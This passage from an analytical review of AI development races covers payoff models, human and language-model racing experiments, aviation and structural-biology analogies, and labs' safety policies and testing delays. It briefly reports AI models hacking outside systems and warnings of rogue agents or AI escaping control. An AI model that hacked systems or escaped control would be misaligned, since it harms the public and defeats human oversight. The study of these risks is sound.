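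Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work and proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. One is a bond that a developer posts before launching and forfeits if it launches without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a developer would wait as long as is best for both sides only if the bond were 2,000, twice one side's loss from a disaster. Tan admits that nobody could post a large enough bond if the disaster would ruin the world. But the 2,000 figure is calculated as if the developer lost the bond only when the AI fails, while under the proposal it would lose the bond after any uncertified launch. If the developer were certain to forfeit the bond, 400 would be enough. The other proposal is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would have to receive about 49% of it. Both proposals need somebody who can collect from the winner, which may be hard because the two players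 in Tan's model are sovereign states.

### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar to the suicide region in a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of building advanced AI first turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Miller's investors reason the same way when they pay for a mine that may contain a monster.

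More firms make the race more dangerous in this model, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If every firm gets more resources, advanced AI always arrives sooner, but with fewer firms than the critical number it can also be safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety. A government might therefore do better to limit the number of firms and then support them than to restrict everyone's computing power.

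Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. This contradicts the assumption behind Tan's cancellation, because the rivals' speed depends on what the first firm does.

### Rivals who watch each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how far two firms will develop a technology if each can respond to the other. Both develop it at the same speed, and either can stop for good at any time. Only further development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

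Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. As long as that month carries only a 2% risk of disaster, both firms continue. When the risk reaches 4%, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each firm knows this about the other, so it can stop knowing that its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms will never continue past the point where the risk equals the gain, here 3%, as long as they see each other's decisions at once and are sure of each other's rationality. A firm with no rival might stop earlier, so competition can make the technology more dangerous, but only up to that point.

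If a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, stopping first may achieve too little to be worthwhile, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. They will certainly do so if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who never stops. This is Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy, since a rational firm that mistakes its rival for a fanatic behaves like one. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

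Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that can also slow down without stopping. In the paper, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI at full speed. AI is harmless unless it gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If it does, it may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger remains until safety research catches up, even if the firms pause. The firms can race, or *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

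For example, suppose that a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 4% and lowers its rival's by 2%, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If the monthly risk is the same however far AI gets ahead, there are three possible results:

- With a risk below 1% a month, the firms cannot keep up pacing, and they race.
- With a risk between 1% and 2%, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
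- With a risk above 2%, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The two limits come from the half month of development that a firm gives up every month by pacing. When both firms are developing, a month's work raises their profits by only 2%, because each firm's progress cancels half of the other's gain. Pacing together therefore costs each firm 1% a month, and it is worthwhile if it avoids a larger risk. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up half of 4%, or 2% a month. If the risk is higher than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

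Greater danger slows this race, contrary to Tan's conclusion, because a leader that slows down makes itself safer. Faster safety research also helps. If it moved at 80% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.4% and 0.8%.

In this model, stronger rivalry widens the range of risks at which the firms could either race or show restraint, depending on what they expect of each other. If a month of development lowered the rival's profits by 3% instead of 2%, the firms would gain little by developing together, and they could agree to pace themselves at any risk above 0.5%. But racing would still be an equilibrium at risks up to 2%.

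Pacing can also come too late. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, a pause means a long wait during which the danger continues, so the leader may prefer to keep racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a new system, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts and keep it even after both start to race. In the first example, if the firms discount future profits by 3% a month and the risk is 1.2% a month, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 11 months between development and release. If the risk is 1.1%, the longest such delay is only about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

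### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a shared rule by returning to the AI Futures Project scenario. In that scenario, the critical period of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of disaster. Three labs each choose what share of their computers to use for making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, and a disaster at any lab ruins all three.

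One lab wins a prize of half the industry's final value, and the three labs split the other half equally. Finishing early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. If all three finish together, each has a one-third chance of winning, while a lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance.

Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Somebody who ran all three labs for their joint benefit would accept the month if it removed at least 0.25%, because the only cost is that the profits come later. This is the waiting rule for a lone developer. A racing lab demands 8.3%, or 33 times as much, for three reasons:

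1. Its profits also come later, which accounts for the same 0.25%.
2. A disaster would hurt all three labs equally, but each counts only its own loss. It therefore demands three times as large a reduction in danger, which adds 0.50%.
3. Finishing a month later also worsens its odds of winning the prize, which costs it about 2.5% of what it expects to earn. Because it counts only a third of the danger, this adds three times as much, or 7.5%.

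The second and third reasons are the two forces that separate a race from a common rule. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of them. (The 37 months follows from Gan's formula.)

| Forces at work | Computers used to improve AI | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (three racing labs) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
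| Uncounted danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the risk that comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after the other force, the labs' failure to count the whole danger. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the labs already count the whole danger, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The two shares average about 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times the weight that a lab counting all of it would.

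If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Removing the contest then accounts for 69% of the reduction if Gan does it first and 20% if Gan does it second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted danger becomes more important than the contest.

A weaker rule, which can delay the labs by no more than 12 months, achieves much less, leaving at best a 47% chance of disaster. More safety research also reduces the risk less than a common rule does. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 6% under a common rule without the extra research and 4.1% with it. In another case of risk compensation, the racing labs respond to the extra research by taking the rest of their computers away from customers and using them to improve AI. The risk would fall further if they did not.

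More labs make the race worse, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If the strength of the contest stays the same, the chance of disaster is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. For these figures, Gan assumes that the danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds danger, the labs may each slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

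### Complete openness and one lab's restraint

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each discovery would also make every lab's AI more powerful and more dangerous, and the lab that made it would have to consider the whole increase in danger. When labs race separately, each gets the full benefit of its own speed while its rivals bear most of the added danger.

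Real openness falls well short of this. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and it may keep some research to itself. The discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, and anyone else with enough computers, however careless. Fudenberg and Koh recommend a more modest openness, since an evaluator can report a lab's progress without revealing its methods.

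Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk of disaster much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. When one of three labs holds back slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times the share each lab is sure to keep. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend could therefore have the opposite effect in some markets.

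Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up again. For a similar reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race. But in Gan's model each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period, so the labs cannot punish one that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can start racing again when they see a rival cheat, and that threat can sustain an agreement. A pledge therefore has a better chance than in Gan's model if the labs can see each other's progress and respond before any of them gains a decisive lead.

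### Where the numbers come from

Gan's inputs are illustrative, as the paper makes clear. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan assumes that racing labs use half of their computers to improve AI, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced this fast, but it cannot show that competition makes them do so.

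This also explains why the contest matters so much. At a research share of 50%, another month of delay would remove 8.3% of the danger. Later profits and the uncounted danger can explain why a lab would refuse a month that removed up to 0.75%, and Gan attributes everything above that to the contest. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and a head start still improved the odds as much, racing labs would use only 8% of their computers to improve AI, and the chance of disaster would be 49%.

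The 69-month figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the labs' computing power doubles every six months. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, which is the only reason a lab that devotes 0.06% of its computers to improving AI can finish. The common rule also serves only the labs' interests. Gan leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and what everyone outside the industry would lose in a disaster.

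For some inputs, the model cannot produce the assumed race, in which all three labs settle on a 50% share. No strength of contest leads to that result if the critical period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%. In the second case, this is because another month of delay removes so little danger that the labs would use more than half of their computers to improve AI even if there were no prize to win.

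## Experiments on racing and carelessness

In the model, Gan assumes that the labs race. Researchers can test whether competition makes people careless by paying volunteers to race, or by comparing work done with and without competition in a real profession.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han and colleagues' earlier model of racing teams into a game for online volunteers. Two players each represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more each round, with 2.4 units to Safe's 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it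 lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices create a risk of a setback, which wipes out everything a player has earned in the race. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, can have a setback. The risk rises with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

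Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people chose Unsafe about as often at both levels. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

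The table helps show how reckless this was. It gives the units a player can expect from a nine-round race if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, two careless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so the 64% in that group doesn't show recklessness. At 60% and 90%, two careless players earn much less than two careful ones, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize against an opponent who always plays Safe. Even in the 90% group, making one such choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99. Teams in the 2013 model have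 the same incentive when a tiny cut in safety is enough to overtake a rival.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This is the behavior expected in an assurance game. However, the researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

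The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, though this result was barely statistically significant. Averaged over all situations, a player's position made no clear difference.

The game includes three premises of the race argument: the winner gets a large prize, being careful takes time, and the players cannot make a binding agreement. It leaves out the premise that a racer bears only part of the danger, since a setback in the game hurts only the careless player. So people cut corners even though they bore all the risk themselves, and they might cut more if others shared it.

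The loser of the race kept only about 5 to 17 units, so losing was financially almost as bad as a setback. This corresponds to an enmity of roughly 0.9 on the scale of the earlier models, and the payoffs somewhat resembled those of a total war. But the stakes were £2, and players had no reason to think that the other player sought total victory or to fear what the winner would do next.

A more serious limitation is that every participant had a rival. The experiment shows that people in a race are often careless, but they might have been just as careless alone.

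### The same task with and without a rival

An older experiment does make that comparison. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave students at Arizona State University a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. Students could uncover one tile a second and had to guess which colour was more common. They earned 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

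Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier student and earned nothing for a grid that student had already guessed correctly. Tiokhin and Derex were imitating science, where a researcher whose rival publishes first may get little credit.

A rival makes waiting much less attractive. Suppose a student is 75% sure after uncovering a few tiles. Guessing immediately earns her half a point on average, and a point is worth 15 cents. If she is playing alone and uncovers more tiles until she is 90% sure, her guess earns 0.8 of a point on average. But if a rival who is right 80% of the time guesses while she is uncovering those tiles, her guess earns only 0.16 of a point on average.

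Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles before guessing and were right less often. The solo players also had a reason to hurry, because they could fit more grids into their 20 minutes. The competitors had a fixed number of grids and no time limit, so a deadline can't explain why they were hastier.

Competition might also make people work harder, which could make up for their being less careful. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex had some students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no evidence that students solved the problems faster when they had a rival, though the result was inconclusive.

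This is good evidence that people will trade accuracy for speed when only the first correct answer pays. It is not much help in judging how much danger they would accept, because a student could lose at most 15 cents on a hasty guess, and one who lost to a rival went on to the next grid.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-company race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%). The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the same rounds.

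People played very differently from one another, which the human average does not show. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play, 340 of them human, into eleven common patterns. The human records included all eleven, but the 60 records they sorted from Claude Opus 5 all fell into two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, yet about half of its records fitted none of the patterns. Repeated games by one model are therefore much more like repeated games by one person than like games by many different people.

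The models also reacted to different things. The opponent's previous move best predicted the next choice for both human players and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended very little on that move and more on who was ahead. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. According to the table above, that is close to the best policy for two players who always behave alike.

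Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small GPT models. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't clearly support the prediction that more competitors mean less safety, but they aren't a fair test of it, because adding players also changes the payments. When everyone chooses Safe in a round, each player earns 1 unit in a two-player race, earns nothing in a four-player race and loses 0.2 units in a five-player race.

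These numbers may not mean much. Pham and colleagues could greatly change a model's behaviour by adding a sentence about the executive in charge of its company. When they changed the executive's personality from the most cautious to the most daring, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, a taste for gambling had made almost no difference.

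A model may also play without understanding the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and what a choice was worth only 17% of the time. The other models may well do better, but a sensible-looking series of moves doesn't prove that they do.

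The rules build in the same premises as in the human experiment, and the models had no money at stake. Pham and colleagues describe one personality that believes rival firms can gain only at each other's expense, which is close to Hanson's total war, but they give no results for it. This treatment would be easy to run on people as well as models, and it would test Hanson's argument more directly than anything else in this literature.

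### Playing at states and companies

Role-playing exercises give participants a wider range of choices. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu. Each turn, a team divides its research budget and chooses up to two other actions, which can be anything from a treaty offer to a cyberattack. It chooses them without knowing what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

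*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies in the games usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own plans. Espionage was widespread. Teams rarely managed to cooperate unless a government forced them to, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down.

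Two of the recurring storylines are relevant to how much winning is worth. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so none had a decisive lead. A national bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which resembles the preventive war in Fearon's theory.

These games come closest to total war of all the evidence on AI races in this section, because the players can decide that defeat is intolerable and act on it. Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried about war and came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement was in place, which in the payoff models amounts to lower enmity.

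The games are poor evidence of how often any of this would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that companies "often" neglected safety but don't count the cases, and the facilitators filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, judged the moves, decided how safe a finished AI was, and wrote the paper. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, and many players already worried about the dangers. The study also had no version of the game without a race for comparison.

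Players don't suffer the real consequences of starting a war in a game, so they risk little by making bold moves, and they may do what makes a good story. A game like this is most useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked, or weak points in a proposed treaty. For instance, a government might learn that it had no plan for the theft of its leading company's model, but the game would not show how likely that theft was.

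### Biologists who fear being scooped

The best field evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also records objective measures of the quality of each result, such as the finest detail visible in the data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these records to test whether scientists do worse work on proteins that more teams want to study.

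They analysed 20,434 proteins whose shapes were new to the archive. For each, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts available beforehand, such as the species it came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

Promising proteins were about 60% more likely to attract competing teams. Teams finished them around two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical result for a promising protein was worse than roughly three-quarters of the results for unpromising ones. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations between projects with the same lead scientist, so it doesn't arise just because careless people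 choose popular topics.

Hill and Stein tested whether the gap might arise because important proteins are harder to study. Taking account of a protein's size and complexity reduced it by only a tenth. They also compared other laboratories with publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia publish papers on only 19% of their results, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have much less reason to fear a rival. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell by much less. Subtracting their results from those of the other laboratories suggests that competition shortens projects by about four months and lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate, because the consortia may also care a little about being first.

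They then tested the idea with a survey experiment that asked structural biologists to imagine having early results for a project. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would submit a paper after 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for those told this was unlikely. But the first group planned only 3.4% less checking, on a score covering steps such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. For the most substantial steps, the drop was 5% to 10%. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly gave similar answers.

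People may understate their own carelessness in a survey, but the answers suggest that scientists respond to a rival mainly by stopping sooner and still keep most of the checks they consider essential. This fits the milder conclusion of the race argument, that competition makes people somewhat less careful.

The study supports the premise that care takes time, and to some extent the premise that the racer bears only part of the harm. A rough model of a protein may be good enough for a paper but useless for designing a drug, and about 35% of the competing laboratories' results were too coarse by one common standard. Other scientists later recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, though nobody could repair a disaster with advanced AI this way. Hill and Stein estimate that such improvements to protein models have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

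These races do not resemble total war. The companion paper *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that they are not even winner-take-all. A team that loses is only 2.6% less likely to publish its result, though it is nearly 20% less likely to get into a top journal. According to a summary by iSchools, an association of university information schools, 877 structural biologists surveyed greatly overestimated both the chance of losing such a race and how much losing would hurt them. Hanson accused governments of the same error. So people can rush and do worse work for a prize that is smaller than they think, even when they bear each other no ill will.

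### Why competing airlines became safer

Commercial aviation is the standard example of fierce competition without a collapse in safety. In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and routes. Price wars followed, and famous companies such as Pan Am eventually went out of business. Flying nevertheless became much safer. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Much of the improvement came from better engines and warning systems, so the record shows only that competition didn't prevent it.

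Several premises of the race argument don't hold for airlines. The government deregulated fares but kept regulating safety, so every airline must follow the same safety rules. Care still takes time and money, and a manufacturer may spend years getting a new aircraft approved, but a competitor can't legally skip the process to get ahead. A careless airline also bears much of the harm it causes, because crashes are widely reported, independent investigators publish the cause, courts award damages, and frightened passengers switch to other airlines. Askell and colleagues explained the behaviour of drug companies in much the same way. Finally, no airline could use one good year to dominate its rivals permanently.

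These protections can fail. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, and it decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The changes affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and it didn't describe the software in the pilots' manual. Airlines made matters worse by pressing Boeing to spare them the expense of retraining pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. The regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

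Governments then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost many billions of dollars. The case shows that a safety rule works only as well as someone independent enforces it, and that aviation safety relies heavily on learning from accidents. Regulators could ground the 737 after the second crash because the accidents had left them and most of the planes unharmed.

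Aviation also provides an example from a real total war. During the Second World War, about 15,000 American airmen died in flying accidents inside the United States. The armed forces were training huge numbers of pilots as fast as they could, and they accepted losses that would have shut down any airline. Inexperience explains part of the toll, since many of the dead were beginners in unfamiliar aircraft, but they were flying so soon because the military was hurrying to win the war.

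## What AI firms and governments have done under competition

The wartime air forces accepted those deaths because they had an enemy to beat. An AI company or a government may hurry because it fears a rival in the same way, or simply because it wants customers, and its haste alone doesn't show which. The sacrifices it is willing to make are better evidence of its motive. An actor that considers a rival's success nearly as bad as disaster will lose money to hold the rival back, and will keep racing even when it thinks the danger is large. An ordinary competitor will sell its rival almost anything at a good price, and has reason to accept only small extra risks.

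### Company policies on careless rivals

The leading AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections that a model with those abilities needs. Some of these policies make the protections depend on what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has really changed the level of danger. It must also announce that it is lowering them, judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under its framework of the same year, Meta considers whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a danger that another developer's model already poses counts for less.

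This reasoning makes sense for misuse but not for accidents. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will go to whichever model gives it, so once one model answers freely, refusals by the others prevent less harm. With accidents, if two companies each run an AI with an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%, so the second company adds almost as much danger as the first. Even for misuse, if a company relaxed its safeguards and its rival then fixed its own model, people seeking harmful help would turn to the first company's model.

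Anthropic has gone further. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It expected to loosen this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause, in an update that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the most significant so far. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

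Anthropic gives its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It dropped the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, which is how restraint breaks down in an assurance game.

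People disagree about how much of a promise it had been. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic let people get a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

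Anthropic's new policy has an appendix on competitors. The appendix applies to *highly capable* models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
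| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is close | No commitment, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

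In the first row, Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety, the kind of pause Bostrom calls burning a lead. In the second, it promises restraint if everyone else shows restraint, but that condition is hard to establish. If Anthropic had four such competitors and were 90% sure that each was showing restraint, independently of the others, it would be only 66% sure that all four were. If Cotra is right that AI has already doubled the company's pace, this part of the policy applies now, with several competitors not far behind.

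Anthropic's stated motive is fear that a less careful developer would win, not a desire for conquest or a fear of lost sales. In the 2013 model, that fear is enough to make teams rush even when they have almost no enmity toward each other. But a company that cared only about profit could publish the same policy and give the same reason, so the policy is weak evidence of Anthropic's actual motives.

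### Less time for testing

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. In 2024 the Washington Post had reported complaints from employees that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference.

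OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated tests had made its checks more efficient, which is probably true but only a partial answer. Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, so each new one may differ less from the last and need fewer new tests. It would help to know how long a developer with no rivals would spend on testing. Hill and Stein could compare hurried biologists with publicly funded consortia that had little reason to race, but no consortium is building leading AI models.

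Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that in September 2026 The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is more damaging than a short test that may miss a problem, because somebody had found a problem and reported it. The story appeared while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was on stage presenting new products, including a personal assistant.

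Rivalry is an obvious explanation for the haste, but firms could have hurried without believing in total war. In the two-speed example, firms that barely mind losing still go fast if they think the extra risk is small, as the executives may have. An overconfident company would act the same way even without competitors.

### Safeguards and delays

Competing companies have also taken precautions that required more computing or delayed a release. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. An early research version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT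 agent, also without proof that they were necessary. That month it also postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August.

In an older case, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began to deploy Claude only after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller. Its restraint achieved less once a rival had started the race. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous. An ordinary profit-seeker would probably not have done that on purpose, though few people knew in 2022 how large the market would be.

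In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower race to superintelligence and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. He warned that rogue AI agents might overrun the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

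Alongside that essay, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch story that Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes. In the earlier example of a developer choosing its launch date, six weeks of safety work would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 50% to about 53%.

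The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A fixed wait slows development by a larger proportion when development is faster. If each model helps to build the next and this takes 60 days, the wait stretches the cycle to 74 days and cuts the pace by 19%. If AI shortened the work to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace, and it would limit development to 26 generations a year however fast the work became. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

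Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race. If Anthropic's own researchers keep using models that nobody else can buy, the company gets a speed-up that its competitors lack.

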